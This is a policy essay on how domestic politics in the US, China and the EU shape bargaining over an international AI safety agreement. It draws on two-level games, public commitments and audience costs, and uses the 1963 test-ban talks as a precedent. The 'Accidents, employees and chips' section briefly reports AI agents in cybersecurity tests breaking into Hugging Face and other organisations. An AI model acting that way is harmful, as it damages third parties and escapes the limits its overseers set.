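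The Kennedy Round of trade talks, which ended in 1967, ran into a different problem. American customs officers valued certain imported chemicals at the price of the competing American product, a method called the American Selling Price. If an import cost $1 and the American version cost $2, a 40 per cent duty came to 80 cents, or 80 per cent of what the importer had paid. American negotiators agreed to abolish the method, and European governments made some of their tariff cuts on chemicals conditional on its abolition, but Congress refused to abolish it. Putnam treats this as a classic case of involuntary defection.

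Other governments now had good reason to doubt American promises, so Congress changed the procedure. Under the Trade Act of 1974, it would vote on a trade agreement as a whole, within a fixed period and without amendments, a process that became known as fast track. In return, Congress got committees through which industries advised the negotiators during the talks. Putnam thinks the committees also won the industries' support, because their members saw what negotiators would have to give up to meet their demands. When the next round of talks ended in 1979, the House approved the result by 395 to 7 and the Senate by 90 to 4, and the United States finally dropped the American Selling Price.

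No fast track exists for an AI agreement. Congress could create one and set up committees like those used for trade, with seats for AI companies, safety researchers and the states that already have AI laws.

### How the United States could approve an AI agreement

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed the balance of seats in Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. The new Congress convenes in January 2027.

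| Route | Approval needed | Republican senators needed if every Democrat agrees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 11 | 34 senators can block it |
| Statute | Both houses, in practice with 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature | 4 | Congress can amend it and the president can veto it |
| Executive agreement | The president | None | It gives the government no new power over companies, and the next president can drop it |

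An executive agreement is by far the easiest option for a US president, and it would be enough for incident notification between governments, but not for mandatory testing, which the president could impose only if a law allowed it. Executive agreements can also be short-lived. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and President Trump has since taken the United States out of it twice.

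The election did not give Congress a role in the talks. Only the president can send the Senate a treaty, and Trump opposes foreign rules on AI. Congress could require testing at home against his wishes, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which means winning over at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. For now, the Democratic majority affects which agreements would pass but has little influence over whether Trump proposes one.

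Some members of Congress would reject an agreement for being too weak. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. Other members will object to any delay that might help China. President Wilson faced the same problem with the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, which some Americans thought too harsh on Germany and others too lenient. When critics want opposite things, a negotiator can't win approval simply by winning more concessions from other countries.

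### The fight over state laws

Before Congress can approve an international AI standard, it has to settle whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state AI laws, as the Trump administration wants. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports two failed attempts to attach pre-emption to unrelated bills. When the White House published a legislative plan in March 2026, AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that any pre-emption law would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

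The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors every six months and pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

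After the election, Trahan began to rewrite it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, Lau and colleagues write. Some state Republicans also dislike preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

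This matters abroad because relief from state laws is the main thing Congress can offer the industry in return for accepting a binding standard, a side-payment in Putnam's terms. A floor offers less relief, since a company could comply with the federal standard and still face a stricter rule in California. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that what matters is one "harmonized national approach". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) raises the question of whether a floor would leave the industry with today's patchwork. It probably would for a while, which would weaken industry support for any international standard that came with a floor.

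A foreign government may care less about stricter state rules, since one that wants American models tested for at least 30 days loses nothing when a state asks for 45. But a ratified treaty generally overrides conflicting state law, so governors and state attorneys general would have reason to check closely whether an AI treaty is another way to pre-empt state law. More of them will be Democrats, since the party now has 30 governors and won full control of six more states.

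### Campaign money and the midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future wants light federal rules. It raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First supports stricter rules, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million its main group had raised.

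The side favoring lighter rules won more seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two races still undecided, and 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But many of the 41 were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* notes that Leading the Future lost most of its competitive races, including a Senate seat in South Carolina. Its clearest win was the defeat of Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a June primary in that state. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

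Neither network tested its message much on the general electorate. According to a count by The Intercept, reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

The election result makes it politically acceptable for Congress to regulate AI, but it is much weaker evidence of what voters want the rules to contain. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice, and two-thirds expected AI to harm society more than it helps. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won by campaigning on unease about data centres. But a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would give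 NBC the same answer, and only the second has a view on testing frontier models. HR NEWS also reports that in polls before the election voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, and the Democratic wave had other causes.

### Accidents, employees and chips

The campaign followed a summer of accidents. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. AI company employees added to the pressure with a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and some of the companies' heads also called for a slowdown. Such calls make it harder for a government to claim that its whole industry opposes common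 rules.

The accidents do not seem to have changed many minds about AI itself. In September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed since March. More likely, the accidents made having no agreement look worse, which widens a win-set. They also gave legislators a concrete example to cite.

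Access to advanced American chips is one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in return for safety terms, and the administration is divided over it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads on relations with China, while Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department licenses chip exports. In November, Bessent blamed Commerce for failing to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling, according to Mint. Commerce formally issued a rule that month limiting China's remote access to chips, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Asked whether the cabinet disagreed over China, Bessent said all its members were committed to following Trump's instructions.

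Congress may prevent the United States from offering chip sales to China as a concession. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one of the proposals would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The concession may no longer be worth much, though. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May and none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is developing its own.

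### Who can block an agreement in China and the EU

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the formal power to ratify treaties, but the committee follows the Communist Party's leadership, so the real decision comes before any text reaches it. The military, the security services and the ministries that regulate AI and promote the industry can all object at that stage, out of public view.

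This should give Beijing a wide win-set, meaning that many possible agreements could win approval at home. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't credibly say that domestic pressure rules out a concession. Chinese negotiators who refuse to give outsiders access to model weights are therefore more likely to cite national security than opposition in the legislature.

Local officials in China can still block an agreement in practice after Beijing signs it. They depend on growth and investment, and a leading AI company brings both. In the first years of China's 2013–17 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent in its own inspectors. Provincial officials could shield an AI laboratory in the same way. This would be involuntary defection, even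 though no legislature had rejected the agreement, and it would look like deliberate cheating to Washington.

The EU has more formal vetoes than either. The Commission negotiates, the member states approve the result in the Council, and the European Parliament must consent to most agreements in areas where it makes law. Where the Council decides by qualified majority, at least four governments with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a text. France and Germany together have about a third of the population, so they would need two allies. When an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, national parliaments usually have to ratify it too. They would probably have to ratify anything on military AI, because national security remains each state's responsibility.

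Domestic opposition in the EU has blocked or delayed international trade agreements. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39 after large street protests, although the EU and most of its members had signed it. In 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up a trade agreement with Canada for weeks. EU negotiators are therefore easy to believe when they say that a deal would never pass at home, which helps them in bargaining. This credibility helps less in AI, because the United States and China could reach an agreement without the EU.

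### What voters say they would accept

American support for AI rules is broad and fairly steady. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found that 58 per cent of a nationally representative sample wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, an online survey of 5,154 adults put support at 62 per cent among Democrats and 57 per cent among Republicans (Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 2026). The surveys used different methods, so the small changes mean little. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center finds the lack of a partisan divide striking when Americans disagree along party lines about nearly everything else.

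Support is even higher for specific rules. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults (margin of error 2.8 points), 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky one. The 1,007 likely voters in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) (margin of error 4.2 points) preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered and liked pre-empting state laws least. The institute campaigns for caution, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion. Respondents also give up nothing by approving of independent review in a survey.

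Other pollsters included a trade-off in their questions. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between care and speed. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development. The September survey in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about the pace of AI and about China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll that raised the prospect of falling behind.

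| Survey | Who answered | What the question set against caution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, ±3 points | Rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China" | 8 in 10 chose care, 2 in 10 speed |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults, ±2.5 points | Nothing; a separate question covered China | More wanted to slow AI than to stop it, but most said the US must develop it faster than China |
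| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Potentially falling behind other countries | Split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Independent standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour, 9% against |

Support falls most when pollsters state explicitly that the United States might lose its lead. A slower product is a mild drawback, which 86 per cent accept. Politico asked respondents to accept that another country might get ahead, and many refused, especially Trump voters. Fox News also mentioned China, yet its respondents favoured care by four to one, perhaps because "rapid" development sounds reckless compared with managing the risks.

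How important Americans consider competition with China also depends on the question's wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 per cent called it important to compete with China on AI, while 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in front, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, slightly under half called that competition "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

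Only an experiment could show how much fear of a rival affects support for a testing rule. A pollster would tell a random half of respondents that China was about to overtake the United States, then compare the two halves' support. None of the results above comes from such an experiment. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a 2023 survey of 1,118 people in which a majority rejected the argument "better us than China" in all five questions that presented it. The AI Policy Institute commissioned that survey too, and repeating an argument in several forms doesn't show what respondents would have said without it.

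The results above also leave out the option that matters most here, an agreement that binds both countries. On the closest question, from 2024, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 50 per cent of 1,040 respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a very powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent preferred to race for a decisive advantage over Beijing. The first option involves rules that the United States would impose, whereas an agreement would require it to accept some itself.

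Still, the CBS result suggests that an agreement might be more popular than restraint by one country. Many Americans want AI to slow down and also want to stay ahead of China. They can't easily have both if only American companies slow down, but they could if Chinese companies did too. Putnam uses the term synergistic linkage for cases like this, where a foreign deal creates an option that no domestic vote could, and some opponents of a policy change sides without changing what they want. This effect depends on voters believing that China would comply, and support for testing in general doesn't show that voters would believe it.

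### Whether public concern has changed a negotiating position

The dates suggest that public opinion did not drive the American position. Most Americans already wanted strict regulation in April 2025, but Trump still signed the order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The next day, Fox News began the poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI.

The administration began to act in May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how fast attackers could exploit software flaws. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reports that officials then considered making developers get government clearance before releasing certain models, and that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the approval of new drugs. The order that Trump signed in June was voluntary. The incident channel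 with China followed in September, after the accidents. Each step came soon after officials had a new reason for fear, while poll results barely changed.

Public opinion may still have made it politically easier for officials to act once they wanted to, and an administration facing midterms had reason to look responsive. In the October poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But if he was responding to voters, he did much less than they said they wanted. He took the steps that required least of the companies and continued to reject a slowdown because China might gain from it.

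Congress has responded more clearly, and Trahan's rewrite is the best example, but Congress does not negotiate with Beijing. The polls are also all American, so they can't show whether voters have influenced the EU, let alone whether public concern affects China's leaders.

The new Congress could change the American position more directly by requiring tests before release. American negotiators could then truthfully tell other governments that they had no power to accept less, much as A's negotiators could once their legislature insisted on 35 days.

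## Announcing a firm position in public

Even without a law to cite, a government can make its position look final by announcing it so publicly that backing down would be humiliating. This can win better terms, but it can also cause the talks to fail.

### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from the situation in the testing-days example. At any settlement inside the agreement zone, at least one party would have accepted less, and the other knows it. Each therefore concedes only when it believes the other won't.

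A negotiator can therefore gain by becoming unable to concede. Schelling imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what the house is worth to him and has no reason to believe that $16,000 is his final offer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

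Schelling spent five years working on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, and on military negotiations. He recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw his ideas "evidenced continually in practice" during that work.

Governments can't usually commit themselves to a position by placing bets, but the 1956 essay describes other ways for negotiators to do it. Officials whose position is fixed by law can hold firm if the legislature clearly won't change the law in time. Union leaders can persuade their members that $2 an hour is achievable, so that the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. National representatives can make statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions to be made".

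These tactics work only if the other side sees the commitment and believes it. For a public pledge, people have to know both the original demand and the final terms, or they can't punish a retreat. The tactics can also go wrong when both sides use them. Schelling describes two people bargaining by letter who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, and the sale falls through. Governments that announce their demands just before a summit run the same risk. If both sides fear this outcome, they may agree to negotiate in secret.

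Schelling thinks a principle makes a firmer commitment than a number, because it is hard to believe that anyone would hold out for exactly $2.07½. In AI negotiations, "no foreign inspectors in our laboratories" should be a more convincing position than "no more than 31 days of testing".

A party that wants to retreat needs an excuse, and its opponent may benefit from supplying one. If A had promised 40 days of testing, for example, B could offer 33 days before release and 7 days of monitoring afterwards. A's government could then tell its voters that it had kept its word, although they might disagree if they noticed that the last week was monitoring after release.

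### What a retreat costs

In 1994, Fearon developed this idea into a theory of international crises. The political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position became known as an audience cost. It is separate from the loss of whatever was in dispute, which a leader who concedes suffers even without having made a threat.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, describe two ways that audience costs affect bargaining in Fearon's account. Public threats signal how much a leader cares about an issue, because a leader who cares little is less willing to risk punishment for backing down. They can also lock leaders in, giving them a reason to fight over something they would earlier have conceded. If both leaders lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up at war. Fearon expected democracies to do better in crises,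 since their voters can remove a leader who backs down.

James Fearon's 1997 paper "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" compares two ways of showing resolve, tying hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands by making retreat damaging to itself, so that the other side believes it won't retreat. It sinks costs by spending something at the start that it can't get back. For example, building an expensive testing institute before the talks shows that a government cares about testing, but the money is gone whether or not it later concedes. A public pledge ties the government's hands instead, and does it little harm if the other side gives in but a lot if it doesn't.

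### One pledge, then two

Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar applied audience costs to ordinary negotiations in a 2005 article, *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*. In their model, leaders can publicly demand a minimum before they bargain, and they suffer politically at home if they settle for less.

In the testing-days example, A will accept no fewer than 20 days and B no more than 45, so the even split is 32.5. Now A's government alone pledges to accept no fewer than 40 days, and breaking the pledge would bring the government down. The agreement zone shrinks to between 40 and 45 days, and the even split rises to 42.5. A's gain over no agreement rises from 12.5 days to 22.5, while B's falls from 12.5 to 2.5. B still prefers this deal to none. If A had pledged 46 days, there would be no deal, so A's best pledge is just below B's limit, and B has a strong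 reason to hide that limit.

If A has pledged to accept a testing period of no less than 40 days and B then pledges to accept no more than 25, they can't reach an agreement unless at least one government breaks its word and faces the consequences.

Whether they do so depends on the price. Suppose that falling short of a pledge by one day costs a government as much as losing a quarter of a day in the negotiations. A would then accept 24 days or more despite its pledge of 40, because at 24 days its gain of 4 over its bottom line exactly covers the penalty of 16 × 0.25 = 4. By the same reasoning, B would accept up to 41 days. If the two always split the remaining zone evenly, these are their gains after penalties, with A's first:

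| | B makes no pledge | B pledges at most 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no pledge** | 12.5, 12.5 | 10.5, 13.1 |
| **A pledges at least 40** | 13.1, 10.5 | 10.6, 10.6 |

A and B each do better by pledging, whatever the other does, though only slightly better if the other has pledged too. Both therefore pledge, settle on the 32.5 days they would have agreed on without pledges, and each incur a penalty of about 1.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Leventoğlu and Tarar find that one arises when the two leaders face fairly similar penalties for breaking their pledges, and they see it as a reason to negotiate in secret.

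If the loss for each missing day rises to a full day's worth of benefit, each side gains only 5 when both pledge, while a government that stays silent after the other has pledged still gains 7.5. Each would like to announce first and have the other stay silent. The worst result comes when they announce at the same moment, as in Schelling's example of the letters.

When both leaders make public pledges, the deal favours the one who would suffer more from falling short. If each day short of the pledge hurts A's government as much as losing another full day, and B's only as much as losing a quarter of a day, two pledges produce a deal at 35.5 days instead of 32.5. A leader with angry voters or a rebellious party may therefore get better terms than one who is secure at home.

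So far, each government has known how much a retreat would hurt the other, but in practice it has to guess. Suppose B has made no pledge and can make one final offer. It doesn't know whether breaking the 40-day pledge would bring down A's government or carry a penalty equal to only a quarter of a day for each day missed. Offering 40 days gives B a certain gain of 5. Offering 25 gives it 20 if the penalty is small and nothing if A's government would fall. The lower offer is better on average if B thinks the chance of a small penalty is more than one in four. At even odds, B would offer 25 days, and half the time the talks would fail even though both sides would have accepted 40.

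Tarar and Leventoǧlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, show that public pledges can give a leader leverage even when the two sides know everything about each other. They also find that war becomes possible when both sides make such pledges. For AI standards, the equivalent of war is usually each government keeping its own rules. That does much less harm than a war, so governments may be more willing to risk a pledge.

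### How much voters punish a retreat

These calculations assume that someone at home will punish a broken pledge. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence with an experiment inside a survey of 1,127 American adults. They read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, he threatened to push the invaders out but then stayed out too. Forty-nine per cent disapproved of the president who had made the threat, against 33 per cent for the other. This 16-point gap was the audience cost, and it was larger when the president escalated further before backing down.

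Part of the approval a president loses by threatening force and then backing down may have nothing to do with the broken promise. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) point out that some people disapprove of the threat itself, and they call this a belligerence cost. Their experiment separates it from the cost of inconsistency by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. To illustrate with invented figures, if 60 per cent approved of the president who stayed out, 50 per cent of the one who fought and 40 per cent of the one who backed down, the total audience cost would be 20 points, but only the 10-point difference between fighting and backing down would come from inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

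A leader incurs the belligerence cost as soon as they make the threat. Because backing down doesn't add to it, this cost can't make a pledge more believable.

The results also depend on what respondents assume about the crisis. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes experiments in which participants were told whether the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed. When participants expected success, they already thought less of a president who stayed out, so backing down from a threat drew less additional disapproval.

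Voters may also forgive some kinds of inconsistency more readily than others. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint reporting a summer 2021 repeat of an earlier experiment, found that people punished a leader who promised to fight and then did not. They were no harsher on a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then entered it than on one who behaved consistently. If the same holds for AI, a president who had sworn never to accept foreign rules might lose little public support by accepting some after an accident.

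Even a large audience cost won't stop a leader from retreating if the alternative is worse. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) object that Tomz did not compare the cost of backing down with the cost of going to war, and they measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. In AI negotiations, leaders have to compare how voters would react to a weaker agreement and to failed talks. A pledge of 40 days won't bind a government if its voters would be just as angry about getting no agreement.

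Trade is closer to AI standards than war is, and the evidence from trade is worse for the theory. In *Trade Rage*, Americans read about a president who threatened tariffs on a country with which the United States had a trade deficit. They punished him for making the threat but generally supported backing down. Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2012), another survey experiment, tested whether people care more about whether a leader's words and deeds match or about the policy itself. A broken trade agreement mainly bothered respondents who had no firm opinion on trade. Brutger's *The Power of Compromise* (2020) also challenges the assumption that leaders who compromise must lose support at home.

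Surveys tell respondents about the broken promise, whereas real voters may barely notice it. Snyder and Borghard therefore looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided clear commitments because they wanted to keep their options open. Voters cared more about the policy than about consistency, and they cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. The authoritarian governments that were threatened did not seem to reason about the threatener's voters as the theory predicts.

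Snyder and Borghard treat the Suez crisis of 1956 as the clearest case of an ultimatum. The democratic side backed down, and by their account voters did not punish it. They also reinterpret a favourite example of the theory's supporters, Britain's confrontation with France over Fashoda on the Nile in 1898. The British government published its uncompromising diplomatic letters, apparently to make it harder to back down. But the public was already furious with France and demanding action, so the letters did not create the pressure.

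Defenders of the theory reply that sensible leaders don't make threats they may have to abandon, so historians should rarely see anyone punished for abandoning one. This is a fair point but only a partial defense, because leaders sometimes do abandon their threats, and Snyder and Borghard could examine what followed.

The experiments show that people can dislike a broken threat, but not that a government could use this dislike to win a longer testing period. AI ranked low among the issues that decided Americans' votes in 2026, and few people would remember whether their government had promised 30 days or 40. Levendusky and Michael Horowitz also found, in another survey experiment, that leaders escape most of the punishment when they can point to new information. AI developers produce new test results every few weeks, so an excuse would usually be easy to find. The people most likely to punish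 a retreat on AI are a small audience of legislators, companies and campaign groups.

### The test-ban talks, 1958–63

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva in October 1958 on a ban on nuclear tests. All three could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded such inspections as spying.

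In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a fixed number of inspections a year. This turned a disagreement about principle into one about numbers and seemed to make compromise easier.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 inspections a year | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of tremors | 3, then none from November |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
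| February 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The last Soviet offer rested partly on a misunderstanding. In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also encouraged a Soviet scientist to think that an offer of three or four could lead to a deal.

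Khrushchev had by then committed himself at home. In April 1963 he told Norman Cousins, an American editor, that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections by assuring them that this would secure a treaty. When the Americans asked for more, he said, he looked foolish, and he would not go back to the ministers. His account deserves some caution, because he had an obvious interest in appearing unable to concede more. But it is plausible and suggests that an authoritarian leader can face audience costs among a few colleagues in private.

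Kennedy also had to satisfy the Senate. Influential senators attacked each reduction in the number of inspections the US demanded, and the administration doubted that even a treaty with seven would pass. Kennedy may not have been able to win domestic approval for three inspections, nor Khrushchev for seven.

Five inspections would have been an obvious compromise, but neither side formally proposed it. The two governments had not agreed on how an inspection would work, including how large an area the inspectors could search, so nobody could say how much security the extra four would add. A bare number makes a weak commitment, as Schelling argued, but these numbers had become firm because the Soviet government connected them with espionage and many senators connected them with cheating.

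The negotiators eventually reached an agreement by dropping the question of how many inspections to allow. In May 1963, 34 senators supported a resolution for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which would need no inspectors. Khrushchev publicly accepted a partial ban in July. The treaty signed in Moscow on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Neither leader had to defend the other side's number of inspections at home, whether the Soviet figure of three to the senators or the American figure of seven to Khrushchev's ministers.

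Public positions were only one obstacle to a full ban. Weapons designers in both countries wanted to continue testing, and the dispute over inspections suited them. Fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also gave both leaders reasons to sign some agreement. Because the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the Soviet Union could continue them until 1990 and the United States until 1992. States adopted a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force.

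Public positions can also include an offer, as when the United States opened the naval conference of 1921–22 by volunteering to scrap its own warships. The inspection numbers, by contrast, were demands on the other side, so each concession looked like a defeat.

An AI agreement could follow the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by covering only what governments can check from outside, such as whether a developer published a safety report before a release. It would leave out training inside the laboratory, as the treaty left out underground testing. The United States and China could both sign without admitting inspectors, but some of the most dangerous work would continue without common rules.

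### The EU AI Act as a commitment

A position written into law should be harder to abandon than one announced in a speech. When the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, it set a timetable for the next three years. Bans on certain uses of AI would apply from February 2025, duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most rules for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, would apply a year later.

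The EU's AI Act gave European officials the kind of position Schelling describes. If an American negotiator asked them to waive a duty, they could truthfully answer that only the European Parliament and the member states could change the law. The compute threshold for the most capable models was a weaker commitment than the fines, because the Act lets the Commission adjust it without a new law.

The US government and companies pressed the EU to change its AI Act. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year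 pause.

The Commission responded with its own public commitment. On 4 July 2025 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay.

The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. According to the National Law Review, the law postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and the duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028. From December 2026, it also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

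Apart from American pressure, the EU had a practical reason for the delay. The technical standards for the high-risk rules were late, and without them companies would have faced fines under requirements that nobody had fully spelled out. Some postponement was therefore likely even if Washington had said nothing.

The EU's choice of which duties to postpone also fits this explanation better. It delayed those that depended on the missing standards but kept the core duties for general-purpose models, even though these applied most directly to the leading American developers. Pressure from Washington and the companies may have lengthened the delay or made it politically easier, but the outcome alone can't show by how much.

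The EU took just over eight months to turn the Commission's proposal into law. An American official could not have obtained the same change during a two-day summit, so the Act could bind European negotiators in talks that short. But talks on AI standards can last for years, which gives the other side time to lobby for an amendment. Schelling's condition, that the legislature clearly won't change the law in time, is therefore harder to meet in a long negotiation.

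Regnier's promise seems to have had little effect of its own. Most Europeans had probably never heard of the high-risk deadline, so no large audience would punish the Commission for moving it. The Commission could also use the missing standards as the excuse that Schelling thought a retreating party needs. Businesses and campaigners who had prepared for August 2026 had reason to complain, but they could not stop the change.

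The EU also made the change without getting a new American or Chinese safety rule in return. Other governments now have some reason to treat its deadlines as negotiable, but less reason to expect it to abandon the Act, since the amendment kept the bans and the duties for general-purpose models and added new prohibitions.

An American testing law would be hard to change, because repealing it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, but a president could decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and in 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the deadline. A foreign government told that "Congress won't let us accept less than 30 days" would therefore want to know whether the president intends to enforce the 30-day requirement at home.

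## Leaving the terms vague: the US–China talks on AI

Diplomats use "constructive ambiguity" when they leave a term vague on purpose so that parties who disagree about its meaning can all accept it. This lets two governments that have taken incompatible positions in public sign the same text and each claim that it gave nothing away. The United States and China have relied on it in almost everything they have agreed on AI since 2024.

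### Why negotiators leave terms open

States are most tempted to use vague wording when no precise wording is acceptable to both. In the testing-days example, no number suits both states if A's bottom line is 50 days and B's is 45. But both could promise "adequate testing before release" and let a joint committee decide later what "adequate" means. Suppose the committee will choose either A's reading, 55 days, or B's, 40 days. A does 5 days better than its bottom line if the committee chooses A's reading and 10 days worse if it chooses B's. A should therefore sign only if it thinks the chance *p* of its own reading being chosen is above 2/3, the point at which 5*p* equals 10(1 − *p*). The same is true for B. But the two chances can't add up to more than 1, so if both states sign, at least one is too optimistic and will probably feel cheated when the committee decides.

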